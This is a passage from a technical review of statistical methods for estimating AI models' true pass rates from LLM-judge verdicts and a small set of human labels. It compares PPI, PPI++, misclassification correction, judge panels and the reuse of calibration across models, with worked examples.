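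The researchers tested CaLLM on five datasets with between 709 and about 74,000 comparisons. They used five-fold cross-validation and kept all the answers to a prompt in the same fold. The median error within the worst-affected groups fell by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best competing methods reduced it by 36%, 22% and 31%, though some of those use no human labels. CaLLM also beat ordinary calibration, a fairer comparison because it uses the same labels, in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. The judge's accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. When the researchers also gave the correction model the group each comparison belonged to, the error for length fell by about another third.

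CaLLM had far more labels than most evaluators do. Its smallest dataset left more than 550 comparisons for fitting, and its largest about 59,000. The remaining position error was 2.8% on the largest dataset but 13.4% on the smallest. The paper's guarantees are also weaker for rare groups, whose errors are hard to estimate. With 200 labels, an evaluator would probably do better to name one or two likely sources of contamination and check those directly.

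### When a panel of graders helps

Evaluators often deal with an unreliable grader by using several and taking a majority vote. With three copies of the running example's grader and independent errors, the vote would have a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.78, raising J from 0.60 to 0.76 and the squared correlation from 0.375 to 0.59. If all three copies made the same errors, voting would not change any of these figures.

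The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on the average correlation between its members' errors:

effective votes = number of graders / (1 + (number of graders − 1) × average error correlation)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven developers. The models judged how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other, and each item had labels from 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, adding more judges would never bring the total above 2.6.

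The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. On two related datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli identified the best judge on the same items used for the comparison, which slightly inflates that judge's lead, but with 1,000 items per dataset this is unlikely to explain a lead of 6.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 items, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

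Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. Given the error correlations Yang and colleagues measured, five votes from a Qwen3 model are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes, and five from a MiniMax model to about 1.3. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

Graders with different designs can still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident mistakes of Jev, one of their two decision models. On those items, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Sending a decision model's uncertain cases to a language model therefore saved money but added little accuracy. The gain over the best single judge was at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

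Panels are more useful when the evaluator has labels for learning how much weight to give each judge. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with panels of only the five most accurate. It used half of each benchmark's labels to weight and calibrate the judges and the other half to test them, over 100 random splits. The full panel gave better probabilities on all four benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, its average log loss, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability, was 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five-judge panel. Even a judge that is reliably wrong can contribute, because the fitted weights reverse its vote, so one that is right 30% of the time carries as much information as one that is right 70% of the time.

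This is consistent with Kohli, who counted correct majority votes. Li measured the quality of the probabilities, for which disagreement among weak judges is useful because it marks the difficult items. Without calibration, dropping the weak judges could improve accuracy in Li's data too. Redundant judges added the least. In Kohli's data, even weighting schemes given the correct answers closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel.

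To decide whether a panel of graders is worth having, an evaluator should calculate the correlation between the graders' errors on labelled outputs, then compare the calibrated panel with its best single member on labels that were not used to choose or weight either. Agreement among the graders cannot show whether the panel is worth having, because shared errors also raise agreement. On HelpSteer2, the judges that Rao and Callison-Burch compared with Jev had an average weighted kappa of 0.66 with one another but only 0.31 with the human labels.

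## Estimating the true pass rate and its uncertainty

Once the grader has proved informative, the evaluator has to combine its many verdicts with the few human labels to estimate the true pass rate, and work out how far off the estimate could be. The several statistical methods for doing this give the same pass rate on well-behaved data, but their margins of error differ a good deal.

In the running example, the grader has scored 10,000 outputs and passed 60% of them. People have labelled another 200 outputs, drawn at random from the same model, and the grader has scored those as well:

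| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Human fails | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The even split between good and bad outputs happened by chance. If the evaluator had picked 100 of each on purpose, the 50% human pass rate would not be evidence of how well the model performs, and the misclassification correction would be the only method below that works without weights.

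The evaluator could estimate the pass rate from the grader's verdicts alone or from the human labels alone. The grader's average is 60%, with a standard error of 0.005. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side.) This estimate is very precise but ten percentage points too high. The human average is 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 0.035. It is centred on the right value but uses none of the grader's 10,000 verdicts.

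### The misclassification correction

The grader's pass rate equals J × true pass rate + (1 − specificity). Solving for the true pass rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

**true pass rate = (grader's pass rate − (1 − specificity)) / J**

The grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on the calibration set. It passes 60% of the outputs being evaluated, so the estimated true pass rate is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. Subtracting 0.30 in the numerator removes the passes that the grader would give even if every output were bad. Dividing by 0.60 corrects for the fact that the grader's pass rate rises by only 0.60 as the true pass rate rises from 0 to 1.

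The variance formula in the discussion of label numbers covered only the calibration set. The full version that Lee and colleagues use has one more term, for the deployment set:

variance = [p(1 − p) / n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / bad items + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / good items] / J²

Here p is the grader's pass rate, n is the number of outputs with only a grader verdict, and t is the true pass rate. The deployment set adds uncertainty because its 10,000 outputs are a sample of what the model could write. The three terms in the bracket are 0.000024, 0.000525 and 0.000225. Dividing their sum by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.00215, so the standard error is 0.046 and the 95% interval runs from 41% to 59%.

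The deployment set accounts for only 3% of this variance. If the evaluator graded a million outputs instead of 10,000, the margin would fall from 9.1 points to 8.9. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels, and only more labels or a better grader can reduce it much.

To compute their interval, Lee and colleagues also add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to estimate sensitivity, and to those used to estimate specificity. Without this step, a grader that happened to make no mistakes on a small calibration set would appear to have no uncertainty in its error rates. In the running example, the step barely changes the interval, which still runs from 41% to 59%.

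### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, needs neither sensitivity nor specificity. The evaluator measures the grader's average error on the calibration set and subtracts it from the grader's average on the deployment set:

**PPI estimate = grader's pass rate on the deployment set − (grader's pass rate − human pass rate on the calibration set)**

The grader passed 60% of the calibration set and people passed 50%, so the estimate is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. When every output is equally likely to be selected for the calibration set, this amounts to averaging Egami and colleagues' adjusted values, so it is also unbiased no matter how bad the grader is.

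The standard error calculation counts each wrong pass as +1, each wrong fail as −1 and each correct verdict as 0. With 30 wrong passes, 10 wrong fails and 160 correct verdicts, the calibration set has an average error of 0.10 and an error variance of 0.19. The human labels have a variance of 0.25, so 200 labels give a slightly more precise estimate of the grader's average error than of the pass rate directly. Including the deployment set's sampling variance, the standard error is √(0.24 / 10,000 + 0.19 / 200), or 0.031.

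Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the name in 2023, but the calculation is much older. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that survey statisticians know it as the difference estimator.

If the grader's errors vary more than the human labels do, PPI gives a noisier estimate than the human labels alone, because subtracting the average error adds noise.

### Weighting the grader by how much it helps

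PPI++, from the same group, deals with this by giving the grader a weight, λ:

**PPI++ estimate = human pass rate + λ × (grader's pass rate on the deployment set − grader's pass rate on the calibration set)**

A weight of 0 leaves the human labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The weight that minimises the variance is

λ = covariance of verdict and label / [variance of verdicts × (1 + calibration outputs / deployment outputs)]

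In the example this is 0.15 / (0.24 × 1.02), or 0.61, and the standard error falls to 0.028.

Apart from the small factor of 1.02, this weight is the slope of 0.625 from the table of expected labels, in which a pass counted as 0.75 and a fail as 0.125. Chen and colleagues prove that for pass/fail grading, PPI++ with the best weight is equivalent in large samples to averaging those expected labels over all the outputs. They also prove that no other regular method can have a smaller large-sample variance without further information. The table is therefore the most precise tool available for the model whose outputs people labelled, even though it removed most of a difference between two models.

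On a scale with more than two possible scores, a single weight may not give the narrowest interval. Chen and colleagues simulated a grader that sorted outputs into three categories whose true average scores were unevenly spaced. PPI and PPI++ still produced valid intervals, but estimating a separate expected score for each category, or fitting a flexible curve, gave narrower ones. The difference in width for PPI++, which fits a straight line, grew as the spacing became more uneven.

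### Why the standard errors differ

The misclassification correction has the same form as PPI++, though its formula looks different. The pass-rate formula holds exactly on the calibration set when its sensitivity and specificity come from that set. Subtracting that equation from the one for the deployment set removes the specificity term and leaves

corrected estimate = human pass rate + (1 / J) × (grader's pass rate on the deployment set − grader's pass rate on the calibration set)

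So the correction is the same formula with a weight of 1/J, which is 1.67 here. All the methods compare the grader's pass rate on the two sets, and they differ only in the weight they give the difference. In the example, the grader's pass rate is 60% on both sets, so every method gives an estimate of 50%.

Suppose instead that the grader had passed 63% of the calibration set. The sample might contain too many good outputs, say 110 instead of 100. Or it might contain the right number, and the grader might have been unusually lenient, passing 36 of the 100 bad outputs instead of 30. These accidents are about equally likely, and the methods respond as follows:

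| | Weight on the gap | Estimate if the sample has 110 good outputs | Estimate if the grader passes 36 bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 55% | 50% |
| PPI++ | 0.61 | 53% | 48% |
| PPI | 1 | 52% | 47% |
| Misclassification correction | 1.67 | 50% | 44% |

The correction is exactly right if the sample happens to contain too many good outputs, because it assumes that this explains the whole gap. If the grader instead happened to be lenient on this sample, that assumption produces the largest error in the table. Using the human labels alone is exactly right in the second case but wrong in the first. PPI++ is never exactly right, but its weight minimizes the average squared error over both cases.

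The variance grows with the square of the distance from the best weight of 0.61. PPI is 0.39 away, the human labels 0.61 and the correction 1.05, which is the order of their standard errors:

| | Standard error | 95% margin | 95% margin if sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.028 | ±5.5 points | ±6.8 points |
| PPI | 0.031 | ±6.1 points | ±8.8 points |
| Human labels alone | 0.035 | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
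| Misclassification correction | 0.046 | ±9.1 points | ±34 points |

The last column is for a weak grader with a J of 0.2. As J approaches 0, the weight 1/J grows without limit, so the correction magnifies any chance error in the calibration set. With this grader, ten extra wrong passes among the 100 bad outputs would lower the measured specificity from 0.6 to 0.5 and the measured J from 0.2 to 0.1. The corrected estimate would then be (0.50 − 0.50) / 0.1, or 0%, for a model whose true pass rate is 50%. Some of the graders Fiedler measured were even weaker.

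PPI++ avoids this problem. The covariance in its weight is proportional to J, so a useless grader gets a weight near 0 and the estimate is close to the average of the human labels. Ordinary PPI uses a weight of 1 whatever the grader's quality, and with the weak grader it does worse than the human labels alone.

### How the intervals perform

Lee and colleagues tested the coverage of their intervals, which is the share that contain the true value. They simulated the running example's grader with 1,000 outputs and 200 labels, 10,000 times at each of 21 true pass rates. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few pass rates. The corrected intervals had coverage close to 95% at all 21. This confirms that the formula works when its assumptions hold, but the simulation did not test whether real data meet them.

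They then used human votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people prefer each of six models to its opponents, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. They randomly split the comparisons 100 times, each time using a tenth as the calibration set and the rest as the deployment set. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and coverage ranged from 95% to 99%. However, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so they could distinguish only models of very different quality. The random splits also made the two sets as similar as an evaluator could hope for.

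Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the misclassification correction, unless the grader is perfect or does no better than chance, and that PPI++ with its best weight does at least as well as PPI. Their simulations used 2,000 outputs, between 20 and 200 human labels, and graders whose sensitivity and specificity lay between 0.6 and 0.8. The PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those of PPI, a much larger gain than the 10% in the running example, partly because many of the simulated graders were weaker and many of the true pass rates were far from 50%. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the misclassification correction's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++. With only 20 labels, its estimates were also noticeably biased, because dividing by a noisy J distorts the average result.

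They repeated the comparison on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. People's votes on 10% of the comparisons, between 41 and 49 of them, served as the calibration set. The graders were weak, with J values from 0.14 to 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits, the widths of the 90% intervals were:

| | Average width of the interval | Coverage |
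|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 | close to 90% |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 | slightly above 90% |
| Misclassification correction | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |

An interval 0.96 wide rules out almost nothing, so its perfect coverage means little. The raw grader's intervals had 0% coverage for some pairs of models and nearly 100% for others, depending on whether the grader's errors happened to cancel. PPI++ did not do well here either. By the textbook formula, the human votes alone would have given intervals between 0.23 and 0.26 wide. Graders this weak added almost nothing to the human votes.

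Lee and colleagues accept that PPI can be more precise, but they prefer the misclassification correction because it stays unbiased when the deployment set has a different true pass rate from the calibration set, provided that sensitivity and specificity do not change. Chen and colleagues assume that people labelled a random sample of the set under study. Under that assumption, the correction loses this advantage and PPI++ is clearly better. The two groups therefore disagree more about where the calibration set comes from than about statistics.

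### Very small calibration sets

The PPI++ paper states that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". Mani and colleagues show that this is true only as the number of labels grows large. PPI++ estimates its weight from the same few labels it uses for the pass rate, and a badly estimated weight adds error. With 30 labels and the running example's grader, the estimated weight could easily be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

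Mani and colleagues work out exactly when the grader is worth including, assuming a deployment set so large that its own uncertainty is negligible. For scores that follow a bell curve, PPI++ beats the human labels alone only if the correlation between grader and human exceeds

1 / √(number of labels − 2)

PPI++ stops helping when the grader's correlation with the human labels falls below a threshold, which is 0.24 with 20 labels, 0.14 with 50 and 0.07 with 200. The running example's grader has a correlation of 0.61, well above all three values. The weakest graders in Chen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena test had a J of 0.14, a correlation of about the same size, and fewer than 50 labels. If the threshold roughly holds for pass/fail data, these graders were close to it.

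Reusing the labels also makes the interval too narrow, because the usual formula treats the estimated weight as known. As a remedy, Mani and colleagues examine cross-fitting, which estimates the weight for each half of the labels from the other half. This removes the bias, but each weight then comes from half as many labels. For normally distributed scores, the correlation needed with 20 labels rises from 0.24 to 0.35.

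Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, takes another approach in a Python package called evalstats. The package estimates the PPI++ weight and then recalculates it on 800 random resamples of the labels. It records the share of resamples in which the weight is at least 0.5, and uses that share as a target:

weight used = w × estimated weight + (1 − w) × target, where w = labels / (labels + 20)

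With 30 labels, w is 0.6. If the estimated weight is 0.61 and 80% of the resamples reach 0.5, the package uses 0.6 × 0.61 + 0.4 × 0.80, or 0.69. As the number of labels grows, the result approaches the ordinary PPI++ weight. The package also widens the interval to allow for uncertainty in the weight. Arawjo acknowledges that this can make the method slightly worse at detecting real differences when the grader is strong.

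The package does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 for each model or condition. The 15-label minimum is partly a judgement, so 16 labels are not much safer than 14. Arawjo describes the minimum as loosely based on the simulations, in which 15 labels was the point where false alarms became hardest to control without missing real differences.

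In simulations for the package, Arawjo corrected nine common significance tests with PPI and ran them on data with no real difference between the groups. Each test was run in 2,046 scenarios that varied the grader's bias, its noise and the number of labels. The corrected tests reported a difference about 5% of the time, as they should. In a final check of the whole package, covering more than 700,000 simulated analyses with sample sizes from 15 to 1,000, the intervals contained the true value about as often as intended. These results assume that people labelled a random sample.

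The same simulations show that high agreement does not justify skipping the correction. On marks from 1 to 5, uncorrected tests were most likely to report a false difference when the weighted kappa between grader and human was between 0.80 and 0.90, which most researchers would call excellent. This is probably because a small, consistent bias is easier to mistake for a real effect when the grader has little random noise. For pass/fail grades, higher kappa did reduce the risk, but at a kappa of 0.81 uncorrected tests could still report a false difference about 37% of the time.

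Arawjo also gives an example with real data, using 860 essays that American students learning English wrote on four topics. The average score of six language models had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters on 120 of the essays. A test on the uncorrected model scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). Trained raters had scored all 860 essays, and their scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The PPI-corrected test used only 30 human labels per topic and also found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the example shows that a well-validated grader can produce a false finding, but not how often this happens.

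PPI has a different problem when the grader matches all 30 human labels. It estimates the grader's average error as exactly zero, with no uncertainty, so its interval is the same as the grader's raw interval. Yet a grader that disagrees with people on 9% of outputs has about a 6% chance of matching all 30 labels. When every label matches, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled outputs, one that the grader wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails, and disclosing them. This keeps the estimated error at zero but gives it some uncertainty.

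A pass rate estimated from human labels alone also needs a suitable interval. In Arawjo's simulations of pass/fail data, with true pass rates from 2% to 98%, the textbook 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) contained the true rate just 69% of the time with 15 labels and 88% with 50. The Wilson interval, which includes every rate that could plausibly have produced the observed pass rate, contained the true rate 95–96% of the time at both sizes. Arawjo advises against the popular bootstrap, which builds an interval by resampling the data, when there are fewer than 100 items.

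### Testing whether failures are below a limit

Sometimes the decision depends only on whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The test certifies a model only if there is strong evidence that its failure rate is below the limit, so a model that fails too often has at most about a 5% chance of being certified.

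The method converts the limit on true failures into a limit on the outputs that the grader fails. Suppose that at most 20% of outputs may be bad. At exactly that rate, the running example's grader would fail 70% of the bad outputs and 10% of the good ones, or 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 22% of the total. The evaluator then lowers this threshold to allow for chance:

threshold = 0.22 − 1.645 × √(variance from the deployment set + variance from the calibration set)

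The variances have the same three parts as in the misclassification correction, calculated at the limit and without the division by J². If 200 random labels contain 30 bad outputs and 170 good ones, the threshold is 17.9%. This grader would typically fail 19% of the outputs from a model with a true failure rate of 15%, so the test would usually not certify the model, even though it is within the limit. An ordinary test on the 200 human labels alone has a threshold of 15.3% and would just certify a model with exactly 30 failures. With a better grader, which has a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.98, the threshold is 18.6%. That grader would fail only about 16% of the outputs from the model with a 15% failure rate, so the test would usually certify it.

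Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which the grader-based test is more likely than the human-only test to certify an acceptable model. They compared the two tests on simulated data, toxicity and hate-speech classifiers, and the safety of a chatbot's answers. False certifications stayed at about 5%. With capable graders, the grader-based test certified considerably more of the acceptable models than the human-only test did, though PPI usually did better still.

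Feng and colleagues still argue for modelling the grader's errors, because doing so shows the evaluator what is wrong with the grader. Low specificity means that the grader misses failures, and low sensitivity means that it raises false alarms. Knowing this helps the evaluator decide what to fix or which grader to choose, whereas PPI's average error combines the two. This is a fair point, but an evaluator can report sensitivity and specificity as a diagnosis and still use PPI++ for the estimate. The guarantee against false certification is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The theorem allows a 5% chance of false certification plus an extra term that shrinks as the samples grow, and Feng and colleagues concede that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare, as they often are in safety testing.

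### Using bounds on the grader's error rates

In Feng and colleagues' experiments, a version of the test given the grader's exact error rates beat every practical method, including PPI. In the running example, if sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, the best combination of verdicts and human labels would have a standard error of 0.008, compared with 0.028 for PPI++.

Nobody knows the error rates exactly, but an evaluator may be able to bound them. Suppose sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and specificity is between 0.65 and 0.75. Putting the extremes into the correction formula gives a lowest possible true pass rate of (0.60 − 0.35) / 0.60, or 42%, and a highest of (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.60, or 58%. This range is nearly as wide as the misclassification correction's interval, so bounds are useful only when combined with human labels.

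Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, do this with maximum likelihood. Their method finds the combination of true pass rate, sensitivity and specificity that makes the observed verdicts and labels most probable. Chen and colleagues proved that, without bounds, this method matches PPI++ in large samples. Shen and colleagues restrict sensitivity and specificity to the middle 75% of the values that the calibration set's labels make credible. In the running example, the bounds are about 0.86 to 0.93 for sensitivity and about 0.64 to 0.75 for specificity. The bounds tighten as people label more outputs.

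The restriction adds a small bias but reduces the variance. On a toxicity task and a chatbot-safety task, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and unrestricted maximum likelihood. Shen and colleagues also grouped the outputs by the grader's confidence and gave each group its own error rates. That version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best competing method, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. Without the squaring, these reductions in error are up to about 5% and 16%. The method also carries some theoretical risk, because the paper's analysis covers fixed values for the error rates, not bounds derived from the same labels.

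Bounds from outside the calibration set, such as an earlier evaluation of the same grader, would add information, but incorrect bounds could bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues show that the bias from wrongly fixed error rates does not shrink as the data grow. If the evaluator in the running example fixed the specificity at 0.75 when the true value was 0.70, the estimate would be nearly four points too high. The calculated standard error would still be about 0.8 points, so the 95% interval would almost never contain the true pass rate.

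## Applying a calibration to new models, data and times

If the outputs that humans label are drawn at random, the calibration represents the set they came from, but it may not represent later sets. Developers release new models, users ask new questions, and companies update the models that serve as graders. Evaluators still want to reuse their labels because human labelling is expensive. Whether they can depends on what has changed and how they calibrated the grader.

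### What each method needs to stay the same

Every calibration method reuses some quantity from the calibration set, and its estimate is wrong if that quantity differs in the deployment set. Lee and colleagues set out which quantity each method relies on. The table below adds three worked cases, all using the running example's grader, which has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on the calibration set.

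| Method | What must stay the same | Lower true pass rate | More persuasive mistakes | Obvious mistakes fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw grader | Nothing, but it must already be right | 60% | 70% | 78% |
| Human labels alone | True pass rate | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| PPI | Grader's average error | 58% | 60% | 68% |
| Table of expected labels | Chance that an output is good, given the verdict | 62.5% | 56% | 61% |
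| Misclassification correction | Chance of each verdict, given whether the output is good | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| True pass rate | | 50% | 50% | 70% |

In the first case, the true pass rate is 70% in the calibration set and 50% in the deployment set, while the grader's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues consider this common, because evaluators usually collect a calibration set once and reuse it as new outputs arrive in batches. PPI fails because the grader's average error depends on the mix of good and bad outputs. In the calibration set, the grader wrongly passes 9% of all outputs and wrongly fails 7%, so its pass rate is only 2 points too high, compared with 10 points in the deployment set. PPI subtracts 2 points from the grader's deployment pass rate of 60% and gets 58%. The misclassification correction gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 50%, the true rate.

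Landesberg and Narayan tested this kind of shift on 9,999 Chatbot Arena comparisons in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. When they changed the share of wins for answer A in the calibration set from about 51% to 30% or 70%, their method, which averages fitted labels, was off by 14 points in the direction of the change. The misclassification correction stayed within 0.7 points. When the calibration and evaluation sets matched, their method was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.9 points compared with 3.2 for the correction.

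In the second case, the methods rank in the opposite order. The calibration set and the new model both have a true pass rate of 50%, but the new model's bad answers are more persuasive, so specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The grader now passes 70% of outputs. The misclassification correction still uses the old specificity and gives (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 67%. It counts the ten extra points of wrong passes as good answers, and dividing by J magnifies the error. PPI and the table of expected labels also give estimates that are too high, but by less. The estimate from the human labels alone is right only because the true pass rate happens to be the same for both models.

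In practice, a better model is likely to change both quantities at once. Suppose that 3,500 of the original model's 5,000 bad outputs contain obvious mistakes, which the grader always catches, and 1,500 contain subtle ones, which it always misses. A new model fixes 2,000 of the obvious mistakes and none of the subtle ones. It now has 7,000 good outputs, but half of its remaining bad outputs contain subtle mistakes, so specificity has fallen from 0.7 to 0.5 though the grader hasn't changed. The real improvement is 20 points, but the misclassification correction gives 30 and the table of expected labels gives 11.

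Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, describe the same pattern in social science. Wrongly assuming that the probability of the true label given the score is stable makes estimated changes over time too small. If the analyst instead wrongly assumes that the probability of the score given the true label is stable, the estimates exaggerate those changes, sometimes reaching 0% or 100%. To choose between the assumptions, they suggest asking whether the label or the text comes first. A reviewer's opinion of a product comes before the review, so the same opinion should lead to similar text and scores in different datasets. The text comes first when the label is whether other readers find the review helpful, because that depends on what the review contains.

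Human judgments of AI outputs resemble the helpfulness example, because people read the answer and then decide. An evaluator therefore has little reason to expect a grader's sensitivity and specificity to carry over from one model to another. The chance that an output is good given the grader's verdict may not carry over either, because very different answers can get the same score.

Wu and Resnick labelled social media comments from August 2021, used them to estimate the weekly share of toxic comments in 2022, and reported a range of estimates from different methods. An evaluator can also report a range, using the table of expected labels and the misclassification correction, and treat a wide gap between the two estimates as a warning. But the true figure can fall outside the range, as in the second case, where the range is 56% to 67% and the true figure is 50%.

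The choice of method matters less with a better grader, as Wu and Resnick also found. With a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.95, the PPI error in the first case would shrink from 8 points to 1.4. But if specificity then fell from 0.95 to 0.75, the correction's estimate would still be 11 points too high.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt can change a grader's error rates. They suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as long and short answers, correcting each group's results and combining them. This helps when the evaluator knows which feature matters and has enough labels in each group.

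### Comparing two models with one calibration set

Developers are most tempted to reuse a calibration when they have already labelled the current model's answers and want to know whether a new model is better. In the MMLU-Pro study mentioned earlier, Fiedler treated Qwen 2.5 7B as the current model and Gemma 3 12B as the new one. The two graders received each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the benchmark's answer key, so human grading errors did not affect the results. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

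On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points better than Qwen. The estimates of that difference, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

| | Graded by Mistral Large | Graded by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Misclassification correction, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
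| Misclassification correction, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Shared calibration, which here meant correcting Gemma 3's score with Mistral Large's error rates on Qwen's answers, made the estimate less accurate and gave an interval that excluded the true value by a wide margin. Mistral Large passed 70% of Gemma 3's answers, and 77% were actually correct. Correcting the 70% with the error rates from Qwen gives (0.699 − 0.605) / 0.383, or about 24%. The main cause was the difference in sensitivity, since Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's.

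Using separate error rates removed the confident mistake but left intervals too wide to use. With the same total number of labels as the shared calibration, PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size, and one of its two intervals excluded the true value. Doubling the labels narrowed the PPI++ intervals without bringing the estimates much closer to the true value, so both intervals then excluded it. Fiedler takes this as a reason to distrust every estimate when the grader is this poor. An unlucky split of the questions may also have contributed, because PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled third of the questions when J is as low as 0.09, and all four estimates used the same third.

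Fiedler proposes the difference in J between the two models as a diagnostic. It gave a clear warning in biology, where J was 0.29 lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen with one grader and 0.35 lower with the other, and both intervals were well away from zero.

There was no such warning sign on the mathematics questions. J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both graders. Gemma 3's true score was only 0.3 points higher than the other model's. But shared calibration put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with Mistral Large as the grader and by 5.7 points with Gemma 4 31B, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ with separate calibration gave differences of less than a point, and the intervals included the true difference.

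Fiedler's formula for the error in the new model's estimated pass rate helps to explain why J can miss the problem:

error = [t × difference in sensitivity − (1 − t) × difference in specificity] / J

In this formula, t is the new model's true pass rate, each difference is the new model's value minus the old one's, and J is the value for the old model. When Mistral Large graded mathematics answers, its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.06 lower for Gemma 3 than for the old model. The formula gives an error of about −5 points, and the estimate for Gemma 3 was actually 7 points too low.

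J adds sensitivity and specificity, but they have opposite signs in the formula, so a grader could have the same J for both models and still give a badly wrong comparison. For example, if sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.7 on the new model while specificity rises from 0.7 to 0.9, J stays at 0.6. If the new model's true pass rate is 50%, the shared calibration gives an estimate of 17%.

Fiedler reports in an appendix that something like this happened with Mistral Large on the engineering questions. Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma 3, and its sensitivity was 5.5 points higher. The two differences partly cancelled in J, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. Shared calibration estimated Gemma 3's lead at 20.8 points, when the true lead was 1.2. It is better to compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and Fiedler's reporting checklist already asks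 for both. Doing so would have revealed the problem here, because the interval for the difference in specificity excluded zero. The interval for the difference in Mistral Large's sensitivity on mathematics also excluded zero. Separate comparisons would not have caught the error with Gemma 4 31B on mathematics, where neither difference was statistically clear.

In Fiedler's simulations, the true difference between the models was 5 points, and sensitivity always equalled specificity. With J at 0.3 for the first model, the bias from shared calibration rose steadily as the second model's J increased. By the time the gap in J reached 0.3, the correction had more bias and worse coverage than the raw pass rates. PPI++ with separate calibration kept coverage close to 95% throughout. These conditions were mild because equal changes in sensitivity and specificity partly cancel in the formula.

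Fiedler recommends separate calibration with PPI++ as the safest choice among the methods tested. Shared calibration saves less labeling than it seems to, because the evaluator needs labels for both models to check whether sharing is safe. If those labels show that a grader's error rates are stable across a group of models, Fiedler accepts sharing in later evaluations of those models.

### Checking the calibration on a few fresh labels

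Landesberg and Narayan's procedure includes a check of whether a calibration still holds for each new model. The evaluator first fits a map from grader scores to trusted labels on one model's outputs. For each new model, the evaluator collects about 50 to 200 fresh labels, subtracts the map's prediction from each and averages the differences. An average near zero means the map gives roughly the right overall score for that model. If the average is clearly different from zero, the evaluator refits the map with labels from the new model or declines to report a score for it.

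They tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, answered by five systems. One was Llama 3.3 70B, whose outputs they used to fit the map. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system set up to give poor, confusing answers. GPT-4.1-nano was the cheap grader. GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, so the experiment tests how well a small model's scores predict a stronger model's, and human judgments might behave differently.

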